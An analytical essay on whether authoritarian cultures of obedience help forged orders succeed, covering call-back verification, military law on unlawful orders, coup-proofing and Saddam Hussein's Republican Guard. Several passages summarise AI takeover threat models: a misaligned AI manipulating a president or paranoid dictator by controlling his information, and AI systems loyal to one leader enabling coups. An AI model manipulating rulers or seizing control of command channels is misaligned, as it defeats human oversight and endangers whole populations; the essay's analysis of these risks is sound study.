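# Do authoritarian cultures of obedience make forged orders more effective?

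## Forged orders and how organisations check them

A forged order is a command that someone presents as coming from an authority that did not issue it. The forger may type it on the right letterhead, telephone it in a general's name, or put on a uniform and give it in person. Armies, police forces and ministries act on orders, so someone who forges one convincingly can direct them for a time without holding any office.

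One view is that autocracies are the easiest states to fool with forged orders, because a subordinate who has learned that questions bring punishment will obey a written order rather than ring headquarters to check that the general gave it. The rival view is that autocrats fear their own officers, and so surround every important command with confirmations and watchers. On this view, a forger has an easier time with a rule-of-law bureaucracy, meaning an administration in which published law binds officials and courts can hold them to it. Both views start from fear, but they differ on whether a frightened officer keeps quiet or asks for confirmation.

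### Orders that resemble forgeries

Several other kinds of bad order look like forgeries from a distance, and each gets past a different safeguard.

A hijacked channel is a genuine command channel used by someone not entitled to give the order sent through it. In IC3's *Business Email Compromise*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, some payroll thieves forge an order by sending the payroll office an email that imitates an employee's and asks for wages to go to a new bank account. Others get into the employee's real direct-deposit account. A later notice, IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), describes criminals who take over genuine business email accounts and use them to move money. A clerk can catch an imitation by reading the sender's address closely, but that check fails when the thief controls the real account, because the address is correct.

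A deceived ruler issues the order personally, but on false information. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes a scenario in which an American president is told that enemy missiles are on their way. The warning may be accurate, it may come from a system failure, as some past warnings have, or a malicious actor may have planted it, perhaps through a cyberattack. If the president orders a launch on a false warning, the order is authentic, and anyone who called the president to check would hear it confirmed.

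Much of the worry about AI and command is about an AI manipulating the ruler. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, argues that whoever controls an autocrat controls the whole state, and that an AI would find a paranoid ruler very easy to manipulate. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this idea to democracies. It argues that a rogue AI's simplest strategy is probably to persuade or manipulate the president, because building a separate power base is slow and conspicuous. If so, a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend) might have little need to forge orders. Checking that the ruler really gave an order would not prevent this separate danger.

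The last case is an order that is genuine but illegal. In *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto (2025) asks what then stops a president from using the armed forces to commit crimes, and argues that the military itself should be the final check. In such a case the order really does come from the president, so the officer's difficulty has nothing to do with authenticity.

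### What a recipient can check

Verification is any step a recipient takes to confirm that an order is genuine before acting on it. A clerk who pays a building firm's bills can ask four questions about an instruction, the last of which matters whether or not the instruction is genuine.

An employee can check the sender's identity with a call-back, which means contacting the supposed sender over a separate route. If a man rings, says he is the managing director and wants a payment made within the hour, she can hang up and dial the director's usual number. An FBI advice page, also titled *Business Email Compromise*, recommends confirming payment requests in person or by telephone, and being especially careful when the person asking is in a hurry. Other popular methods are weaker. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), the American government's standard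 for proving who someone is online, does not accept personal questions that supposedly only the right person could answer. Recognising a voice is also weaker, now that software can imitate one.

An employee can check the channel through which an order arrived. If payment instructions at her firm always come through the accounting system, one sent by text message has come through the wrong channel, even if nothing is wrong with its wording.

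She can check whether the sender has the authority to give this particular order. If the sales manager asks her from his own account to change a supplier's bank details, the request is really from him, but he has no authority over those details. Temoshok and colleagues make the same distinction in computing, where authentication gives a service some assurance of who a person is, and the service then decides separately what that person may do.

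She can also apply a legality test, which asks whether an order is lawful, whoever sent it. If the finance director, in person and with full power over payments, tells her to put last year's date on an invoice to cut the tax bill, she can refuse without verifying the director's identity. The test protects equally well against a crooked boss and an impostor who asks for a crime, but it is useless against an impostor who asks for something lawful.

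| Kind of order | Identity | Channel | Authority | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Can expose it | Can expose it, unless the forger imitates the usual route | No help if the forger borrows the right name | Stops it only if the act is unlawful |
| Hijacked channel | Can expose it, through a separate route | No help | No help if the hijacker borrows the right name | Stops it only if the act is unlawful |
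| Order from a deceived ruler | No help | No help | No help | Stops it only if the act is unlawful |
| Genuine but illegal order | No help | No help | Helps only if the sender has exceeded his powers | Can stop it |

### Two ways to be wrong

False acceptance means obeying a forged order, and false rejection means refusing or delaying a genuine one on suspicion of forgery. Temoshok and colleagues require federal agencies setting up an online service to consider the harm from both errors, letting in an impostor and turning away the right person because the checks are too hard to pass.

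The problem is most severe with nuclear weapons. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes an "always/never dilemma", in which the weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. The political scientist Peter Feaver coined the term, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*. Rejecting a genuine order could leave a country unable to answer an attack, and accepting a forged one could start a war. Arceneaux argues that states which let lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis, to ensure the "always", run a greater risk of unintended escalation.

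Reducing either error increases the other because a recipient can judge an order's authenticity only by imperfect signs, such as a signature, a familiar voice or the right code word. Forged orders sometimes carry convincing signs, and genuine ones sometimes look wrong because the general has a cold, the line is bad, or nobody told the outpost that the codes had changed. An officer who demands more signs before he acts will reject more forgeries, but also more genuine orders that were hurried or garbled.

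That trade-off holds for a given test, but a better test can reduce one error without increasing the other. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the American standard now allows biometric systems, such as fingerprint or face matching, to accept the wrong person once in 10,000 tries, down from once in 1,000, and that the change reflects improvements in the technology. Without those improvements, the stricter rule would probably have locked out more of the right people. So a regime that stops more forgeries than its neighbour may be more suspicious, and slower as a result, or it may have found a better way to check.

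How much checking is worthwhile depends on how common forgeries are, how much harm each kind of error does, and who bears that harm. Accepting a forged order may harm an organisation far more than a short delay would, but the junior officer on duty worries more about the delay because he or she answers for it personally.

### Regime type and organisational culture

The phrase "authoritarian culture of obedience" combines regime type, meaning who rules and under what law, with organisational culture, meaning here whether subordinates may question the orders they receive. The two don't always go together. Harari describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one centre and all orders flow out of it, and a democracy as a network with many centres and strong means of correcting mistakes. This description is helpful for whole states, but an army inside a democracy does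 not necessarily work like a small democracy.

The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a compilation for lawyers who advise service members, sets out the rules on obedience in American military law. A court-martial may punish wilful disobedience of a superior officer's lawful command with death in wartime, and with any lesser penalty in peacetime. Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. But they have no duty to screen orders for doubtful points of law, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they know otherwise. A soldier who refuses an order as unlawful risks punishment if the court finds it lawful. In a case from its 2001 term, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces considered a soldier who had been sentenced to a bad-conduct discharge after refusing to wear United Nations insignia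 on his Army uniform. He complained, among other things, that the military judge had ruled the order lawful instead of leaving the question to the members of the court-martial, who act as a jury.

None of this makes it a crime to ask whether an order is real. The offence of wilful disobedience requires that the soldier knew the command came from a superior officer, so honest doubt about the sender ought to be a better defence than doubt about the order's wisdom. But under the same law, it doesn't matter what form an order takes or how it is sent, as long as the soldier can understand it. An officer who holds off only because an order arrived by an unusual route therefore can't be sure he has a defence.

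Civil servants in the same kind of state may have quite different working habits. For German federal officials, questioning orders is part of the job. They are personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do on duty, and an official who doubts an order may have to raise the doubt with his superiors to be free of that responsibility.

Autocracies vary as well. Imperial Japan came close to making obedience a complete excuse. Orbach and Bohrer find in *Let the Commander Respond* that between 1870 and 1945 its army and navy gave uniquely broad legal protection to subordinates who committed crimes on a superior's orders, even when the orders broke domestic law. In August 1936 the commander of a reserve centre in Aichi prefecture asked his reservists whether they would obey a "mistaken order" to murder the prime minister. He reprimanded those who said no and told them to obey every order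 without question, including treasonous ones. In Nazi Germany's army, three commanders who received the same illegal order to kill civilians in the same area responded in three different ways, according to *Ordinary Soldiers* (2016), a teaching case for American military personnel.

An autocrat also has good reason not to want blind obedience. Harari observes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A ruler may therefore prefer troops who stay in barracks until the palace confirms an order over troops who march for anyone with a convincing voice. He can punish officers as harshly for acting on an order they failed to confirm as for disputing his orders. Much of the disagreement between the two rival answers is about whether real autocracies manage to enforce both rules at once.

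### What would count as evidence

The claim that obedience helps forgers needs evidence about why people complied. One example of an autocracy falling for a forged order proves little, since democracies fall for them too. The strongest evidence would be a case in which an officer doubted an order and could have checked it, but obeyed because he feared the consequences of asking. The claim would also be stronger if similar forgeries succeeded more often in organisations that punish questions than in those that welcome them.

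To show that suspicion protects autocracies, we would need cases where forged orders failed because of a check introduced out of distrust. A long period with no recorded forgeries is not enough, since there may have been no attempts. History has many cases of people obeying genuine but illegal orders, but these don't directly test either this claim or the claim that obedience makes forged orders more effective. They show that people will do terrible things when the order really does come from their superior.

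The record is also badly skewed, and probably makes forgers look more successful than they are. A successful deception makes news if it is detected, but a captain who reads a strange telegram and puts it in a drawer leaves nothing for historians to find. Disobedience in general is often this quiet. Mantle (2006), the editor of a Canadian volume on the subject, counts both open mutiny and failing to soldier as hard as one can as disobedience, and the second is hard to tell from inefficiency.

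Comparing countries is also difficult because they don't all report alike. Between October 2013 and December 2023, IC3 received complaints about this fraud from 158,436 victims in the United States and 6,546 everywhere else, about 24 to one, though the fraud had turned up in 186 countries. Americans are more likely to complain to an American office, and a difference in gullibility surely can't explain so large a gap.

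With security services the gap must be wider still. An autocracy has reason to hide a successful forgery, because it humiliates the ruler, and a failed one, because the story would reveal how its checks work. It also has no free press or parliamentary inquiry to force the story out. The autocratic cases that historians can study tend to come from regimes that collapsed and lost control of their archives, or from episodes too public to conceal. The LessWrong essay *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* makes a related point about research on coups, that the cases are few and not independent because countries in the same period share technology and ideas. Forged orders leave fewer traces than coups do, so a count of known successes on each side can't decide between the two answers. Accounts of how a particular order got through, or who stopped it and why, are more useful.

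## The case that obedience makes forged orders work

Someone who telephones a guard post in a general's name needs the officer on duty to act before anyone reaches the real general. The officer might instead ring headquarters, notice that the order makes no sense, consult a colleague, or refuse because the order is a crime. On this view, a security service that punishes questions, tells its officers little and routinely breaks the law makes each of these responses dangerous or impossible.

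### When asking is dangerous

In a bank, calling back to confirm an instruction offends nobody. But in a service built on personal loyalty, an officer who calls the general to check that he gave an order implies that the general's word isn't enough, or that someone is plotting in his name. A suspicious superior may treat either suggestion as disloyalty. People in such systems learn to avoid much smaller offences. In one story from Stalin's Soviet Union, a factory director was sent to a labour camp for being the first to stop clapping during an eleven-minute ovation.

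Simple arithmetic shows how this fear discourages checking. Suppose an officer thinks an order has probability *p* of being forged. A call would settle the matter, but if the order is genuine, his superiors will impose a punishment *c* for asking. If he obeys a forged order, the punishment is *F*. He does better to call when *pF* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *F*). If the punishment for asking is a hundredth of the punishment for being fooled, he should call whenever he puts the chance of forgery above about 1%. If the two punishments are equal, he should obey any order he thinks more likely genuine than not, so he will act on even a rather poor forgery.

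The obvious reply, from the same formula, is that a ruler who fears a coup can increase *F*, or reduce *c* to zero by making the call compulsory, so that no one gives offence by making it.

Fear of speaking up isn't confined to autocracies either. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that American military leaders must be able to challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation, which suggests that some do fear it. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), Senator Kelly sued the defence secretary, who had threatened Kelly's Navy pension because Kelly criticised the Trump administration. Both examples concern criticism and dissent, not checking whether an order is real. Still, someone who risks a pension and can go to court over it has less to fear than someone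 who risks a labour camp, so the fear is probably much stronger in autocracies.

### Secrecy and isolation

An officer who knows roughly what his army is planning can spot an order that doesn't fit. If his company is ordered to surround the interior ministry, and he knows of no quarrel between the army and the ministry, he has grounds for suspicion. Officers in a secretive regime don't have that knowledge, and they have seen genuine orders that were stranger. A minister may well be declared a traitor overnight, so the strangeness of an order is weak evidence that it is forged.

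Most people who receive a ruler's orders also know him only from a distance. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari retells a story about Stalin's son Vasily, who used the family name to frighten people. When Vasily protested that he was a Stalin too, his father replied that neither of them was, because "Stalin is Soviet power", the figure in the newspapers and the portraits. An impostor uses the authority of that public figure, and few recipients have met the ruler himself and could notice a discrepancy.

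An officer who doubts an order might still ask the regiment next door whether it received the same one, but informers make that risky. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its peak. That is roughly one in fifty of the country's approximately 23 million people. If every officer hides his doubts for fear of being reported, each sees only that the others are obeying, and may take that as a sign that the order is genuine.

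But secrecy also hinders the forger. An outsider doesn't know who normally commands whom, what the current operation is called or which general is out of favour, and a mistake about any of these can give him away. So secrecy may protect a regime fairly well against foreigners and pranksters while leaving it vulnerable to forgeries by its own colonels. Informers can also work against the forger, because an officer who is afraid to question the general can instead report the strange order to the secret police, who have the motive and the means to find out who sent it.

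In democracies too, an individual officer will often see only a fragment of a larger pattern, as Shulkitas (2026) observes about American officers in *The Discipline of Refusal*. Shulkitas is concerned with a series of lawful steps that together damage the constitution, but an officer judging whether a single order makes sense has the same difficulty.

### Spoken orders and routine crimes

Officials who order crimes have good reason not to put the orders in writing. Subordinates who regularly receive such orders by word of mouth stop expecting a document, though its absence would be a warning sign in an office that records everything. A forger can then give a false order without faking a signature or stamp, and the recipient has no document to compare with earlier orders or show to a colleague.

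The content of an order also stops helping the recipient judge who sent it. A prison commander who is told every month to make some prisoner disappear learns nothing about the sender from another such order. If his service rarely or never gave such orders, he would immediately wonder who was calling.

Spoken orders usually come from someone the recipient knows, which weakens this argument. A minister who wants a secret killing will probably tell one or two trusted men in person, and they would find it very odd to get the next such order from a stranger. Routine crime can have regular channels, as routine administration does. The argument is therefore most convincing where spoken orders arrive by telephone or pass through several intermediaries. A democratic army shares some of the risk in those cases, since under American law an order can take any form that the soldier can understand.

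### The legality test

A rule-of-law state adds the legality test and can punish soldiers who carry out criminal orders. Under Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, which The Orders Project reprints, a soldier accused of a crime may argue that he was following orders, but this defense fails if he knew the orders were unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Shulkitas connects this standard with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley. Officers today learn to refuse orders to fire on noncombatants, give no quarter, or make civilians suffer by cutting off their food or water.

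Under the test of lawfulness, a forger has to imitate the sender and also ask for something a general could lawfully order. A soldier who applies the test will refuse an order to commit a massacre, even if the forger imitates the general's voice perfectly. He can refuse without calling anyone or accusing anyone of being an impostor, so the test avoids the main danger of a call-back.

Some laws go further and set conditions that an officer can check himself, and the Orders Project lists several. An American officer who sends troops to a polling place commits a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, unless they are needed to repel armed enemies. A president who uses troops under the Insurrection Act, the law on putting down rebellions, must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. If an officer is ordered by phone to march on a city under that act and can find no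 proclamation, he has a reason to hesitate, however convincing the caller sounds.

None of this helps if the forged order looks lawful, and most military orders do. An order to stay in barracks breaks no law, yet during a coup it may matter as much as an order to attack. The inference that military orders are lawful then favours obedience. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals restated that this inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, and that a lawful order must have a valid military purpose. But a soldier who doesn't know the plan can rarely tell whether an order to close a road has such a purpose.

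An impostor's order is never lawful. MLTF's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), a guide from the National Lawyers Guild's Military Law Task Force, quotes the rule that an order is unlawful if it is "beyond the authority of the official issuing it", and an impostor has no authority. But a soldier can discover this defect only by verifying the sender, not by reading the order, and until he does, the inference of lawfulness works in the impostor's favour. In American military law, a judge normally decides whether an order was lawful, but the official commentary on Rule 916(d) allows for a possible exception when the only issue is whether the person who gave it really held a certain position. This suggests that the sender's position and the order's lawfulness are separate questions.

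Many orders fall between the massacre and the closed road, and a soldier can't easily tell whether they are legal. When some Democratic lawmakers urged American troops in November 2025 not to follow illegal orders, Riebling (2025), in *Refusing Illegal Military Orders*, asked what counts as one. An article on the legal website Lawfare notes that American military law contains no exact definition. It advises a soldier in serious doubt to consult a lawyer, unless the situation demands immediate action. A forger who invents an emergency therefore also gives the soldier a reason to skip that consultation.

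Senior officers are hardly better off. Maurer, in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, examines presidential orders to use force at home that look lawful but give generals reason to object, and finds that neither military law nor professional custom gives them clear guidance. Maurer quotes *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Supreme Court denied subordinate officers any right to review the president's judgement. Shulkitas proposes that an officer with a constitutional concern about a lawful order should send the concern in writing to the commander, with a copy to an inspector general. The commander would still decide whether to carry out the order. This procedure wouldn't immediately stop a forged order, but it would bring the order to someone outside the chain of command who might discover that nobody had issued it.

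So the legality test limits what a forger can get soldiers to do, but does much less to stop forgers in general. A good forgery can get someone killed if soldiers routinely kill on command, but if they refuse such orders, the forger has to ask for something that looks like ordinary duty. Even this limit depends on soldiers applying the test, and at My Lai soldiers of a democracy killed villagers when no order could have made the killings lawful.

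### Objections from outside

If an American battalion surrounded a courthouse, reporters would call the Pentagon within minutes, and members of Congress would call soon after. If nobody at the Pentagon had ordered it, the battalion's officers would see the denial on their phones. In a country with a censored press, journalists may not dare to ask and officers may not trust what they hear, so a forged order can keep working after its supposed sender could have disowned it.

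Courts contribute less to this than one might expect. Even an urgent case takes days, while a forger may need only an hour. Maurer adds that American judges hardly ever scrutinise a president's claim that the conditions for using force have been met. The press is faster, but it can report only what has already become visible, so publicity is more likely to shorten a deception than to prevent it. It does nothing about an order carried out of public view. An autocrat can also respond quickly by broadcasting a denial on every television channel at once, provided he still controls the channels and officers believe the broadcast.

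### One paranoid ruler

The best-known recent version of the case against autocracy is Harari's argument in *Nexus* that dictators are probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI. The easiest way for an AI to seize power, he writes, is "by ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". In the Spotmedia interview, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and private organisations, whereas it would need to manipulate only one person to take over an authoritarian system.

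Harari's historical model is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, in charge of both his bodyguards and his communications. In *Nexus*'s account, Sejanus came to hold the real power and Tiberius became his puppet. Harari concludes that power lies where the channels of information meet. A modern dictator who lets an AI system decide what he reads would put it in Sejanus's position. A human institution set up to supervise the AI may limit the dictator's own power, so he has a motive not to create one.

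This argument is about deceiving the ruler, whose orders would still be genuine. Forged orders would work only if the manipulator could send messages in the ruler's name as well as control what reaches him, and if the officers who received those messages had no other way to reach the ruler or acted before using it. An AI that only writes the dictator's morning briefing meets neither condition.

Sejanus came close to meeting both conditions. Harari points out that if Tiberius had resisted, Sejanus could have locked him up on Capri and told the Senate and the army that the emperor was too ill to travel. Sejanus could then easily have invented orders in the emperor's name, and any inquiry to Capri would have gone to him. A servant can forge almost any order when everyone must obey one man and only that servant can reach him.

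But Sejanus lost touch with the details of Rome's security forces, and Tiberius secretly won over Macro, who commanded the city's fire brigade and night watch. Macro overthrew Sejanus, took over the Guard as his reward, and a few years later, according to Harari, had Tiberius killed. One channel outside Sejanus's control was enough to bring him down. The danger Harari describes is greatest where one gatekeeper controls every channel, and an autocrat who remembers Tiberius will keep several.

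### Everyone who has to cooperate

A related argument starts from Harari's claim, in the prologue to *Nexus*, that power always stems from cooperation between large numbers of humans. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the same point about dictators, who need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy running. Anyone who can refuse is a possible obstacle to a bad order, forged or genuine. The report warns that AI systems loyal to a single leader could remove this obstacle by replacing these people.

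Suppose ten people in turn must cooperate with a forged order, and each decides independently. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, the order gets past all ten about 35% of the time. If fear reduces each person's chance of refusing to 1%, it gets through about 90% of the time. A small change in each person's behaviour therefore makes a large difference to the result, which is probably the best general reason to expect a culture of obedience to help forgers.

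But people in a chain of command don't decide independently. Once a captain believes a forged order, the orders he gives his company are authentic, and a sergeant who verifies them will find that they came from the captain. The forger has to deceive only the captain, whose soldiers then obey him out of ordinary discipline. They can still refuse to commit a crime, but they have little chance of detecting the forgery. The forger may not need many soldiers, either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The most important refusals are therefore those of the first officer to receive the order and of any nearby commander strong enough to stop him.

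## The case that autocratic suspicion stops forged orders

Many autocrats keep a force near the palace that could stop a company marching on a forged order. On the rival view, such precautions make an autocrat's army hard to commandeer, because he has organised it assuming that an order to move troops may come from a traitor.

### Why rulers fear their officers most

Rulers have good reason to fear coups. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, explains that rulers worry about coups more than about invasions, insurgencies or protests because those other threats usually take weeks or years to become fatal, which leaves time to fight back or make concessions. A coup is quick and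 favours whoever moves first, so a ruler who underestimates one rarely gets a second chance. Rulers will therefore often accept a weaker army if it is less likely to overthrow them.

For a suspicious autocrat, a forged order and a disloyal general's order pose nearly the same problem, since either could bring troops to the palace without his consent. If his officers must confirm that he has approved a troop movement, they can stop both without working out whether the order is forged or the general is disloyal.

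Armies that trust their officers lack this protection. In Talmadge's account, states that organise an army to win wars let field commanders make many decisions themselves, give each unit one clear chain of command, and let information pass freely between units. Someone who convincingly imitates a colonel can move a battalion in such an army, because real colonels do so all the time. In an army organised against coups, a colonel may not have that power, so there is little to gain by imitating him. One advantage of the trusting army is that an officer who doubts an order can call the unit next door to check it.

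Many autocrats have little fear of coups, however. Talmadge expects this fear to be strongest in military dictatorships and in regimes built around one man, and much weaker in well-established single-party states. Communist North Vietnam let its army train hard and promote on merit, while South Vietnam's rulers, who had good reason to fear their generals, often did the opposite. Young democracies can have coups too. The argument that suspicion stops forgers therefore applies to rulers who fear their own soldiers, not to autocrats in general.

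### The tools of coup-proofing

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler uses to stop the armed forces from being turned against the regime. These measures differ in which forged orders they block.

The most direct tool is a ban on moving troops without approval from the capital. This is a form of central verification, which means that important orders count only if one central office or person confirms them. The ban blocks orders forged in the name of a middle-ranking officer. Because every officer must call about every large movement, calling to check an order also gives no offence. Rulers often restrict exercises too. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research centre, describes how Saddam Hussein limited live-fire training in Iraq because he feared that armed units on the march could provide cover for a coup.

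A parallel force is a second army that counterbalances the regular one. Quinlivan explains that it must be loyal, be based near the capital, have weapons as good as the regular army's, and report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry. Such a force blocks forgeries that travel down the regular chain of command, because even a perfect copy of the defence minister's signature won't get a presidential guard to act if the minister doesn't command it.

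Parallel forces also make it more likely that somebody will decide independently. A guard commander with his own line to the palace can reject an order that the army believes. If a forgery has an even chance of fooling each of three forces, and each judges it independently, it fools all three only one time in eight. In Syria in 1984, such forces blocked each other. President Hafez al-Asad had fallen ill, and his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades in Damascus, seemed ready to succeed him. Other special units faced Rifaat's brigades for about a month, until the brothers met in person and Rifaat backed down. Someone who had seized control of one of these forces by forgery would have faced the same obstacle. But a forger may only need the guards to stay in barracks, and an order to do that arouses less suspicion than an order to march.

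Some regimes attach political officers to their units. In the Red Army during the Russian Civil War, a commander's order was valid only if a commissar countersigned it. This rule stops a commander from passing off his own order as one from above, unless the commissar joins him or believes him. It is weaker against a forgery from outside, because the same telegram may fool both men. A commissar who reports to the party by a separate route has a better chance of catching such a forgery, because he can ask the party whether it knows of the order.

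Secret police with their own communications help protect a ruler against a hijacked channel. Plotters who take over the army's telephones can send whatever they like, but a security officer with a separate line can still tell the ruler what is happening. Quinlivan stresses that a regime needs several security agencies, each watching the others as well as the army. Nazim Kzar was Iraq's only security chief when he tried to seize power in June 1973, and he almost succeeded despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime then created more agencies. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces.

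Informers are most useful before anyone issues a forged order. An officer who plans to send false orders usually needs helpers, and each time the officer approaches one, an informer may report it to the secret police. Informers therefore threaten a conspiracy of colonels much more than they threaten a lone caller in another country, who doesn't need to recruit anyone in the barracks.

These tools seem to make coups harder. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, reviews several studies that found that mutually suspicious forces reduce the likelihood of coups. Erica De Bruin, whose work Talmadge cites, found that such forces make coup attempts fail more often but don't reduce their number. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) also find that balancing forces against each other is effective, and describe it as a way to hinder coordination among plotters. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers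 coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that the measures give rulers more time without removing the underlying risk.

All of these studies count coups rather than forged orders. De Bruin's result is the most relevant, because if attempts continue but fail more often, the checks probably stop troops from moving and don't merely discourage plotters. But a check that stops a rebellious general may not detect a forged signature.

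### Saddam Hussein's army

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, researchers working for the American military interviewed Saddam Hussein's commanders and read thousands of captured documents. Their study, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), found that even as an invasion force gathered in Kuwait, Saddam thought a coup was the greatest danger he faced. He kept several forces parallel to the regular army, and he watched the largest, the Republican Guard, nearly as closely as the army itself.

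A Guard division commander could move small parts of his division on his own authority. To move a brigade, he had to ask his corps commander, who had to ask the Guard's staff in Baghdad. The commander of the Baghdad Division, which was defending the area around al-Kut, said that anyone who made a decision without the chief of staff's approval would be punished. Staff officers who had never visited the area sent him exact positions for even his smallest units. On 2 and 3 April 2003, as American forces made their final advance on the capital, the head of the Guard's II Corps was still asking permission to move brigades.

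Saddam restricted contact between units just as tightly. The head of the Guard's I Corps had to send reconnaissance troops to find the Iraqi units on his flanks because he wasn't allowed to communicate with them. The II Corps commander led two divisions but officially couldn't ask either about the missions it received directly from Baghdad.

At least five security organisations watched each senior commander. They tapped office telephones, recorded meetings and questioned the guards at officers' houses. Before a staff meeting, the II Corps commander made sure every spy was in the room, including those he wasn't supposed to know about, because any spy he left out might report a secret gathering.

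To bring a Guard brigade into central Baghdad, a forger would have needed an order in the name of the Guard's staff, Saddam, or his son Qusay, who supervised the Guard. Everyone knew that the division and corps commanders couldn't authorise the move. If the brigade had set off anyway, several agencies would have reported it to different offices in Baghdad. These rules would probably have defeated most forgers, and certainly most who knew the Guard only from outside.

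But the commanders' accounts also show that headquarters sometimes moved the II Corps commander's units without his permission, and he might learn of it only just before they left. He told the interviewers, "I could not question it." A forged order in the staff's name that bypassed him would therefore have looked normal, and his subordinates had no neighbouring unit to consult. The rules left a forger with very few people worth imitating, but officers were well trained not to question an order that seemed to come from one of them.

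A commander who asked Baghdad for permission chose whom to contact and waited for the answer, so he had much the same protection against forged orders as if he had called back to check one. When he received an unexpected order from Baghdad, he had no such protection unless he called back, and the commanders describe a system in which that was risky.

Saddam also made exceptions for men he trusted. The commander of the Al-Nida Division planned his own training and spoke directly to other division commanders during the war. When the interviewers asked why he had so much freedom, he said he came from Tikrit, Saddam's home region, and the others didn't. Orders from such men got less scrutiny, which would have made their names more useful to a forger.

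The restrictions also changed over time. According to Talmadge's *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Saddam changed how he ran the army in the later years of the Iran-Iraq War of 1980–88, when his view of the threats he faced had changed. Five days before the 2003 invasion, the government announced that Qusay and three trusted lieutenants would each run a region, with sweeping powers over its soldiers and resources, the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *Chain of command was divided*. The II Corps commander's requests in April suggest that this delegation didn't extend far down the chain of command.

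The commanders had just lost a war and had an obvious motive to blame the rules, although their accounts agree on the main restrictions. None of the commanders describes a forged order that the rules stopped. Their testimony is good evidence that fear of a coup can produce very strict checks on troop movements, but much weaker evidence that those checks would detect a forgery.

### Assertive and delegative control

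Peter Feaver, who coined the term "always/never dilemma", applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. Assertive control, which gives priority to the "never", keeps the weapons locked until the centre approves their use. Leaders may withhold the codes or store the warheads away from the missiles. Under delegative control, which gives priority to the "always", officers already have the means to fire, and leaders trust them to wait for an order.

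Feaver's article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* examines which command system a new nuclear state will choose. A ruler who distrusts his officers worries most that they will use the weapons without permission, so he has good reason to lock the weapons. But if an enemy could destroy the arsenal in a surprise attack, the ruler may not have time to send the codes, and will be tempted to give officers the means to fire before any attack comes. A distrustful ruler with a vulnerable arsenal has to decide whether he fears unauthorized use or a surprise attack more.

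A lock offers much better protection against forged orders than a rule does. An Iraqi brigade commander who believed a forged order could have moved his brigade, whatever the regulations required. But an officer whose missile needs a code can't fire it, even if he is completely deceived, unless the forger also supplies the right code. Whether his culture taught him to obey or to argue then hardly matters. Distrust can motivate a ruler to install locks, but a government that trusts its officers may also install them because it fears accidents, as the United States did.

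Feaver reasoned from general principles because reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021) draws on evidence from India, Pakistan and Britain, including interviews with political and military leaders. Arceneaux counts domestic threats to the regime among the main influences on nuclear control, along with a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces and the independence of the armed forces.

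India and Pakistan show why distrust matters more than regime type in the control of nuclear weapons. In democratic India, civilian leaders have kept assertive control. Pakistan, where the army has repeatedly seized power, has given the military primary authority over the weapons. Generals who already run the arsenal have no reason to impose controls that would keep them from using it. Feaver's theory predicts assertive control where a ruler and his officers distrust each other, and that distrust may be absent in a military dictatorship.

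Vipin Narang, another political scientist, objects to the division in a paper for the Nautilus Institute. He argues that every state gives officers the ability to fire at some point as a crisis worsens, and may do so earlier for some weapons than for others. If so, a lock that would stop a forged order when there is no crisis may already be open during one, when a false order is most dangerous and officers most expect a real one.

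### Delays, and genuine orders that look false

A ruler who protects himself this way also causes some genuine orders to be rejected or delayed. In Iraq the delays helped the invaders, because commanders who needed permission to move a brigade couldn't respond quickly to an enemy that moved without waiting for approval. Saddam's choice was still understandable on his own terms, since he had more to fear from a false order obeyed in Baghdad, which might get him killed, than from a late order that might lose a battle and soldiers' lives.

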